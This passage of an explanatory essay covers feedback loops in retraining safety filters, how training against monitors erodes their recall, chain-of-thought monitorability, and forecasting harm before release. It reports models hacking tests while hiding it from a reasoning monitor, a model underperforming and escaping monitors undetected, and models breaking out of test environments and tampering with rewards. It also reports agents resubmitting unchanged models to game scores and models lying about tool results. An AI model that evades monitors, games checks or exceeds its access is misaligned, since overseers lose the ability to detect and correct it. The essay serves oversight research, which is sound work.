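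To find the optimum, we have to include the effect of θ on the outcomes. The average squared error after deployment is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable point is about 0.143 and the optimum is 0.25. A developer who starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and approaches 0.143 without ever reaching the optimum.

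Suppose that heads means a harmful conversation and that 80% of conversations are in the group X = 1. Both assumptions are invented additions to the example.

| | θ = 0 | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm when X = 1 | 50% | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual harm when X = 1 | 60% | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Average squared error | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Harm in all conversations | 56% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

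The stable model's predictions are exactly right, while the optimal model overstates the risk in the larger group by 7.5 percentage points. The optimal model still has a lower squared error because its predictions push the outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In this example, steering increases harm, and the least accurate of the three models is the safest.

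The most accurate prediction can also lead to the least harm. In the opening example, predicting slightly more than 30% gives the lowest squared error, and it keeps the safeguard on and harm at 20%. That prediction has the lowest error only because outcomes are more predictable at a 20% risk than at a 40% risk. The loss in all these theorems measures prediction error, so neither a stable point nor an optimum has to minimise harm. A developer who wants less harm has to compare the harm that results from each decision rule, not the accuracy of the model behind it.

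The developer also can't tell from the data at a stable point whether another model would cause less harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. The developer would have to try another model to find out.

### Retraining on the whole history

The theorem above assumes a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove that limit by changing what counts as stable. They consider algorithms that update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

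Suppose such an algorithm produces T models, and the developer picks one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable to within the average regret, meaning that no single model would have an expected loss lower by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The proof works because the algorithm produces each model before it receives the next outcome, so the gaps between observed and expected losses are due to chance and average out to zero, leaving only the regret.

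The main theorem requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm with low regret, but it makes no assumption about how people respond. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the guaranteed bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For a strongly convex loss, retraining on the entire history shrinks it faster, at about (log T)/T. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

The opening example shows that this kind of stability can do little for safety. If the developer refits the model to all past data instead of only the latest round, the predictions go 40%, 30%, 33%, 30% and 32%, and settle near 30%. No other constant prediction would have a lower squared error on the combined data. But the predictions alternate between the threshold and just above it, so the safeguard keeps switching on and off and harm still averages 30%.

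Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. They also note that, in the worst cases, a stable solution can have the highest possible loss after deployment, and they leave open which conditions would make stable solutions good.

### What survives retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that repeated retraining can recover the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model strongly affects its own data. Hardt calls this part the stable signal.

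In the simplest version, the average outcome is α times the signal plus κ times the model's prediction, where κ is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes κ as β, but it is unrelated to the smoothness β above.) The developer also adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, a technique known as regularisation. Each round of retraining then gives

new prediction = (α × signal + κ × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

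The predictions converge if the size of κ is less than 1 + δ. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how a website ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Even with no penalty, the first model's influence falls by 10% per round, so about 90% of it is gone after 22 rounds, and the predictions end up reflecting quality.

With stronger feedback, a penalty can still make retraining converge, but it distorts the predictions. If α is 1, κ is 2 and δ is 4, the predictions settle at a third of the signal. A category with a signal of 45% then gets a predicted risk of 15%, although its actual harm rate, including the feedback, is 75%. The categories would still be in the right order, which is enough for ranking search results, but a safeguard that turns on at a predicted risk of 30% would stay off for this category.

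Even the order is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong in every category. Hardt also assumes that deployment never completely removes any kind of input from the data. A filter that always blocks one kind of request violates this assumption, as it violated positivity in the earlier comparisons.

His equation offers a shortcut. In the coin example, the first three values of θ are 0, 0.1 and 0.13. The second change is 0.3 times the first, so the developer can infer that ε is 0.3 and calculate the stable point without further retraining. This works only if the response stays the same between rounds. If users' behaviour also changes for other reasons, the ratio of the two changes no longer measures the feedback.

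Hardt extends the argument to language models that train partly on their own output. If 10% of each new training set is fresh, high-quality data and the latest model generates the rest, the error again shrinks by 10% per round. The error shrinks much more slowly if the developer keeps all the old data and adds the same mixture each time. Reducing it tenfold then requires multiplying the number of rounds by roughly ten billion.

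The same arithmetic would apply to a filter that a developer retrains on its own past verdicts plus some correct human labels. Keeping every old verdict would preserve the first filter's mistakes for a very long time. Hardt's results are purely mathematical and assume that each model fits its training distribution perfectly.

### Testing for feedback before deployment

A developer may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. It can check with a test by Gower-Winter and Krempl, which assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes. In the opening example, the developer would mark conversations as high or low risk regardless of their content. The harm rate would be 20% in the high-risk group and 40% in the low-risk group. About 40 conversations per group would give an even chance of detecting this difference, according to their formula. The developer can run the test before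 it trains a model.

Gower-Winter and Krempl checked their formulas on six public datasets, including medical and loan records, to which they added simulated responses to predictions. They knew of no real dataset collected explicitly to study this kind of feedback, so they also adapted data from the Japanese fashion website ZOZOTOWN. The site had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome.

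On the full data, the test found an effect of position for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). In random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, it detected the effect only 52% of the time. In the women's data, it reported an effect in at most about 4% of runs at any sample size. These rates are only a rough guide to the test's accuracy, because nobody knows, independently of the test, whether position matters for either group.

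The effect in the men's data was tiny, and only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click, so the test had the same difficulty as a holdback trial on a rare harm. The test also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and are labeled correctly. Because it compares only overall rates, it can miss feedback that raises harm in one group of users and lowers it in another. And a developer can't responsibly mark dangerous requests as low risk at random, so the test is best suited to mild harms or to predictions that reviewers see but the safeguard ignores.

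### Users who respond slowly

Users of an AI service may need weeks to notice a new filter, learn what it blocks and change their habits. The basic theory leaves out this delay, so a given model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. Suppose that each week users make 20% of the adjustment that remains. After one week, the data reflect only a fifth of the eventual response. A developer who retrains then and sees little change might conclude that the model is stable. After ten weeks, the data would reflect about 89% of the response.

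Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the entire history of models. Their guarantee still holds, but it compares the models with alternatives on the data that users actually produced. It doesn't account for how users would have behaved if the developer had deployed one of the alternatives all along.

Releasing less often can help even without a delay. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated a developer that deployed a new model either after every observation or after collecting many. Frequent deployment generally worked better when the model had little effect on the data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong. A developer that suspects a strong effect therefore has a second reason to retrain less often.

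### Thresholds and attackers

Most filters act only when a score crosses a threshold, which conflicts with the assumption that small changes in a model cause small changes in the data. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, with students just below it more likely to graduate than those just above.

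A threshold is less of a problem when a model scores conversations individually. If the scores of a million conversations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the treatment of only 10,000 of them. The total response can change fairly smoothly even though each conversation faces a sharp cutoff. In the opening example, by contrast, one prediction determines the treatment of a whole category. A developer can avoid the worst jumps by scoring conversations separately or by phasing the safeguard in as the predicted risk rises.

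The theory is harder to apply to attackers. Perdomo and colleagues list fraud detection as a performative problem because fraudsters adapt to the system, but the loan applicants in their simulation respond gradually. Each applicant shifts their features in proportion to the model's weights, because larger changes are penalized more. Someone trying to get past a filter, however, may fail many times, find one wording that works and share it. A small change to the filter could then cause a sudden rise in harm, and the developer would have no reliable value of ε for the convergence condition.

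Farina and Perdomo's theorem allows for attackers, because it permits any response. But it requires a random choice among models, which could help attackers who can retry. If a harmful request gets past 30% of the filters in a mixture, and the developer picks a filter independently for each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could assign one filter to each account, but attackers may have several accounts.

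The theorem also covers only the outcomes in the training data. If an attack gets past both the filter and the people or systems that label conversations, it enters the next training set labeled as harmless. Retraining then teaches the filter to allow similar requests, and the recorded prediction error can fall as harm rises. The developer needs some labels from audits that don't depend on the filter, and these audits should include conversations that the filter confidently scored as safe.

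## Training against a monitor and then relying on it

A filter that learns from its own past decisions affects its data indirectly, through users. A developer can also train a model directly on the verdicts of the monitor that watches it. Training then favours whatever behaviour gets flagged less, and the developer may still be using the same monitor to decide whether the model is safe.

### Observing, selecting and training

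A developer can only observe, reading the monitor's results and leaving the model unchanged. It can select, testing several candidate versions and releasing one that passes. Or it can train against the monitor, penalising the model for each flag so that flagged behaviour becomes rarer in the next version.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of candidate versions are bad, and that an audit flags 90% of the bad versions and 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are bad and 800 are good. The audit would pass 20 of the bad ones and 720 of the good ones, so a version that passes has a 2.7% chance (20/740) of being bad.

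If a candidate fails, the developer can train and audit new, independent candidates until one passes. The probability is still 2.7%, because every new candidate comes from the same population and faces the same audit. The developer discards about a quarter of the candidates, but selecting this way doesn't weaken the audit.

The candidates have to be independent. Suppose instead that the developer resubmits the same version up to five times and the audit's errors are random on each run. A bad version then has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and a version that passes has a 9.3% chance of being bad. Small edits between attempts could have much the same effect, since a slightly edited bad version is probably still bad.

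Now suppose the developer trains its candidates against the audit, and this cuts the audit's recall to 30%. Of the 200 bad versions, 140 now pass, so a version that passes is bad with probability 140/860, or 16%. Without the audit, the probability would be 20%.

That calculation leaves out the intended benefit of training, which is to make bad versions good. Suppose training succeeds with half of them, so only 10% of candidates are bad. With recall at 30%, a version that passes still has an 8% chance of being bad, about three times the original figure. Training would have to cut the share of bad candidates to about 3.4% to break even.

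A developer can't tell from the pass rate that the monitor's recall has fallen. In the last example, the pass rate rises from 74% to 88%. A developer that still assumes 90% recall will calculate that only 2.5% of candidates are bad and that a version that passes has a 0.3% chance of being bad. A falling flag count is ambiguous in the same way, but here the developer's own training caused the loss of recall.

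### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's reasoning. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from what it reads. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two parts of it in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They warn that their scores don't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

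*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two ways training can affect monitorability. Both arise in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Direct pressure occurs when the grader scores the reasoning itself. The reasoning may then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully, a concern for which the paper cites Baker and colleagues. Indirect pressure can occur even if the grader sees only the final output. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so training that makes answers look good may also change the reasoning.

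### Rates before and after a repair

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and for evading a chain-of-thought monitor. Hidden tests separated correct programs from "hacks" that passed only the visible tests. The researchers deliberately picked a stage of training at which the model often cheated and concealed it, so its rates of cheating and concealment show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is.

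They then tried to repair the model with further training, with and without a limit on how far its behaviour could shift. They evaluated all three models with a fixed monitor.

| | Trained against the monitor | Repaired, no limit | Repaired, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Recall on hacks | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

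These rates imply that the monitor flagged about 1.6% of the first model's programs, although 86% were hacks. After the repair with the limit, it flagged about 13%, roughly eight times the earlier share, even though hacking had fallen by more than two thirds. A developer who judged the repair by the flag count would therefore have rejected it.

The repair rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer that follows it. For each problem, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each with an answer. The reward for one pair is

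log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average p(answer | each piece of reasoning))

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose there are two pieces of reasoning, and an answer has probability 0.8 after its own and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before division is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If both pieces are so vague that the answer has probability 0.5 after either, the reward is zero.

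The limit applies to the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning. It discourages the model from raising its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. The repair doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

Even after the repair with the limit, the monitor missed most of the remaining hacks, but there were far fewer of them, and undetected hacks fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%. Without the limit they fell to about 5%, but there were many more false alarms and fewer correct programs. The comparison starts from the damaged model, so it measures how much the repair helped, not how much damage the original training did. Anwar and colleagues also accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

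Monitorability can fall even when no monitor is involved in training. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning. An AI judge scored the reasoning's legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. On the science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. In mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The judge rated the reasoning in general, so the scores don't measure how many harmful plans a monitor would have missed.

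### Accidental grading of reasoning

Developers have sometimes trained on models' reasoning by mistake. OpenAI exposed chains of thought to automated graders during some of the training of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own report on the error. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a larger error, in which Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and noticed only after the error had affected three models.

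OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' rewards, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised.

The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up about 15 in every million attempts, far too few to move an average. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to leave out such statements and otherwise reason as before, so the monitorability score would not change.

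The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning statements at only about 3%. But large companies run so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the amount in most published experiments. A model affected this way would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, but the developer would lose the earlier evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

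### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

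The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But scores on its standard monitorability evaluations also declined, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so output length alone would not explain the difference.

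OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour. If the monitor behind those flags read the models' reasoning, lower recall could explain part of the drop. Assuming few false alarms, recall would have had to fall by about half to explain all of it. That seems like a large fall for a monitor that also has access to the model's actions, and Astra did better in other OpenAI tests too. Still, the drop in flags is weaker evidence of better alignment than it would be if monitorability had stayed the same.

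Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the decline comes from training against monitors. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything down. But the experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly about the precedent. They did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

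### Rules for training in 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that they call for automated graders that cannot see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. OpenAI would therefore train on what a model does and keep its reasoning for observation. This removes direct training pressure on the reasoning, but penalties on actions could still change it because the same parameters produce both. The developer would therefore have to keep measuring monitorability.

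Anthropic faced a related problem after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for detecting attempts to escape a test environment. In evaluations, flagging an attempt blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a version of the classifier for them, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". Most of the training had resumed by August 31.

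Anthropic doesn't explain the modification, but the reason is clear. If a flag ends a training task early, the model earns less, so the flag acts as a penalty even though nobody wrote one into the reward. Leaving flagged attempts out of training would not fully solve this, because attempts that cheated without being caught would still earn their reward.

### The argument for reserved measures

A reserved measure is one that the developer uses to evaluate a system but never to train, select or tune it.

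1. Training against a measure favours every change that improves the score, including changes that leave the harm in place and make it harder to detect.
2. The score alone can't separate those changes from real improvements.
3. The measure's error rates may therefore differ after training from what they were before.
4. To decide on a release, the developer needs a measure whose error rates it knows.
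5. A measure that has had no influence on the system has not been under this pressure, so its error rates are more likely to have held.
6. The developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, selection and tuning.

Anthropic saw the problem in step 1 while training its model Mythos Preview. The model piled on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. This and other signs of gaming led Anthropic to discard three days of training in February 2026. A developer that measured honesty with the same grader used for the reward would have seen an apparent improvement.

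Step 5 is the weakest. A second monitor that the developer has never used will probably lose recall too if it looks for the same signs as the one used in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which trains models to be easier to monitor, partly guards against this by using different models for training and evaluation. A Qwen model supplies the judgments for reinforcement learning, and three other models serve as monitors in the evaluation. One of those three is also from the Qwen family and may share some of the training judge's blind spots, so agreement from the other two is stronger evidence. A human audit of the trained model's actions would be even further from the training signal than any model that reads its reasoning.

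A developer can also use up a reserved measure without putting it into the training code. If staff see a poor result, adjust the training, and run the measure again, they are selecting for models that score well on it.

### How often a developer can reuse a test

In machine learning, a holdout set is test data that the developer keeps out of training (unlike a holdback group, which is live traffic). It gives a fair estimate of a model's performance because the developer built the model without it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study what happens when the developer tests on the same holdout set repeatedly and uses each result to help choose what to test next.

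Even picking the version with the lowest measured failure rate biases the estimate of that rate. Suppose that 100 versions each fail on 5% of prompts, and that the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. The best version will appear to fail about 3.4% of the time, by luck. Testing it on a fresh set of prompts would bring the estimate back to about 5%. The bias is harder to correct for when the developer uses earlier results to choose what to try next, because the developer can't list in advance all the versions it might have tried.

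Dwork and colleagues give a bound based on how much the developer has learned from the test. If the past results can be written as k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, each of which could lead to a different next analysis. If any one analysis would mislead with probability at most β on fresh data, the risk of being misled after those answers is at most 2ᵏβ. With β at one in a million, the risk after ten pass-or-fail results is at most about 0.1%. After 20, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. A score reported to three digits carries about as much information as ten pass-or-fail results, so a developer can reuse a test more times by looking only at whether each version passes. The bound covers the worst case, and ordinary reuse may do much less damage.

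Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets a developer reuse a holdout more times. The developer submits a quantity, such as a failure rate, and the algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are. Otherwise it returns a figure with calibrated noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the developer has overfitted stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size.

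These guarantees apply to independent samples from a fixed distribution. They protect against overfitting to particular test cases, but not against training that lowers the grader's recall.

### The cost of setting a signal aside

A developer that keeps its best monitor out of training gives up what may be its best means of making the model safer. In the audit example, selection alone cut the risk from 20% to 2.7%, but it needed independent candidates. A company that spends months training one large model can't discard a quarter of its attempts, so it has to find out what went wrong and fix the model it has.

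Ignoring detected cheating in training can also be dangerous in itself. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

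A developer can act on such findings by repairing the tasks that rewarded the flagged behaviour instead of penalising the behaviour itself. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated those only after repairs. Repairing a task puts less pressure on the model to hide cheating than penalising it does, because the repaired task no longer rewards cheating. However, environments with undetected cheating stay in training, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

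OpenAI trains Astra against some automated attackers and keeps others for testing. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed tests of resistance to jailbreaks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also improved against attackers that adapted over several messages and differed considerably from those in training. These results are better evidence of general robustness than OpenAI's figure for prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the model reads. Resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach for both training and that test.

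### Automated researchers and the measures that judged them

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most extensive evidence that training on safety scores can work, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, running each for about half an hour and comparing results.

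The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the study calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

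The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Each figure is the best of many noisy results, about 150 in a typical run, so it is somewhat too high. To check these figures, Chen and colleagues held out another benchmark that the agents never saw, but they also used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it became part of the selection process. The only measure not used in these searches was Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with the model.

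The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This suggests that a developer can train on safety scores without making them useless if it combines several scores that are hard to satisfy with the same trick.

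Petri also showed a difference that did not appear in the optimised scores. In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These runs matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks, but under Petri the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, as in the example of the repeated audit. One such attempt ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because it read the agents' reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic adds that this might not hold for future models.

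These results seem to conflict with the coding experiment, in which training against a monitor left the monitor almost useless, but the pressures were very different. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for evading one monitor and picked a stage at which it had succeeded, while the automated researchers had half an hour of training per method and several benchmarks to satisfy. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

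They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score. They rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which ruled out one way of raising the score without improving behaviour. Anthropic would need another audit, not used in the search, to learn how much of the 65% reflects safer behaviour.

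## Forecasting the next version from the last version's traffic

Before releasing a new version, a developer wants to know how often it will cause harm. A holdback trial can measure that only after release, so until then the developer has to rely on tests and on records of how people used the previous version.

### Why test results may not carry over

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used for a measurement and the data the system later receives. Test prompts often differ from everyday ones because developers choose many prompts that made earlier models fail. A new version can improve on these prompts while getting worse in everyday use.

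The environment can differ too. In real use, a coding assistant works on a company's own files, its web searches return different pages from day to day, and some of its tools fail. A test usually provides a small, simplified copy of these conditions. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

Finally, releasing a new version changes what people send, so even a perfect copy of the last version's traffic may be a poor guide to the next version's. Users bring harder tasks to a more capable model and may give up on requests that it refuses. In performative prediction, the distribution map describes how the data depend on the model.

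### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs changes, and the developer knows how, it can correct its estimate with importance weighting. Let old(x) be the share of old traffic that consists of input x, and new(x) its share of the new traffic. The developer runs the new version on n inputs drawn from the old traffic, and Yᵢ is 1 if the reply to input xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it is not. The estimated harm rate on the new traffic is

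(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × Yᵢ, where w(x) = new(x) / old(x)

Since old(x) × w(x) = new(x), each input counts in proportion to how common it will be in the new version's traffic. The weights in a random audit work the same way, except that they correct for the developer's choice of what to read.

Suppose that 90% of the old traffic is chat and 10% is coding, and that the new version replies harmfully to 0.1% of chat inputs and 1% of coding inputs. On the old mix, its harm rate is 0.19%. If coding will grow to 30% of traffic, each coding input gets a weight of 3 and each chat input about 0.78, which raises the estimated harm rate to 0.37%.

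Now suppose that the new version can also operate a web browser, and that 5% of the new traffic will use this feature. The old version never received such requests, so old(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined, which is another failure of positivity. Chat and coding contribute about 0.35 percentage points to the harm rate, and the browser requests could add anything from zero to five points. The developer knows only that the rate will be between about 0.35% and 5.35%, however many old conversations it has.

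Inputs that were rare in the old traffic make the estimate noisy. If a kind of request grows from 0.01% of traffic to 1%, then 100,000 old conversations contain about ten examples, and each is weighted 100 times as heavily. A single harmful reply among those ten would raise the estimated harm rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The formula also requires new(x), which nobody knows before release. A developer can try several guesses, or assume the mix of inputs will stay about the same and give every input a weight of 1.

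### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, makes that last assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
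2. Have the candidate, the model that the company may release, write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, and freeze a measurement procedure for each. OpenAI used fixed instructions for an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
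5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders prevents the developer from changing the standard after seeing the results. But any harm the graders miss will be missing from both the forecast and the later check, so the method predicts the monitored rate, not the true harm rate.

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

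### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category. No model failed the test there, so the prediction was "no change". When the difficult prompts did predict a change, they were right seven times out of ten. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change substantially. Across all 27 rates in the comparison, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

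OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its predicted rates, with some errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

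The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools well, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed it. But the simulation also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and in calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Both rose. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, so a developer who trusted it would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was about to triple.

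OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, but according to the paper, the researchers registered only their first forecasts, dated March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. They also corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes.

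The forecasts did not significantly beat the previous rate, whether made in March (p = 0.64) or April (p = 0.20), or in the corrected analysis. Timing mattered more in the comparison with the rates that difficult prompts would predict, where p was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for April's and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the last result is not confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones that OpenAI made before the release, therefore did not significantly beat either alternative, although a test on nine categories can detect only a fairly consistent advantage.

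The audit for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This retrospective result covers one fairly common behaviour, so it is little help in estimating how many subtler problems such an audit would miss.

### Environment error and prefix error

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. This splits the forecast error into two parts:

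forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on own traffic) × (replay on own traffic / real rate)

The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulated environment, so a difference between them, called the prefix error, comes from the prefixes. The replay and the real rate involve the same model and kind of traffic, so a difference between them, called the environment error, comes from flaws in the simulation.

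These errors can cancel, so a good forecast alone doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic. For example, if the old prefixes raised a rate by 60% and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would be only 20% too low.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product. They have since fixed that difference, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helps.

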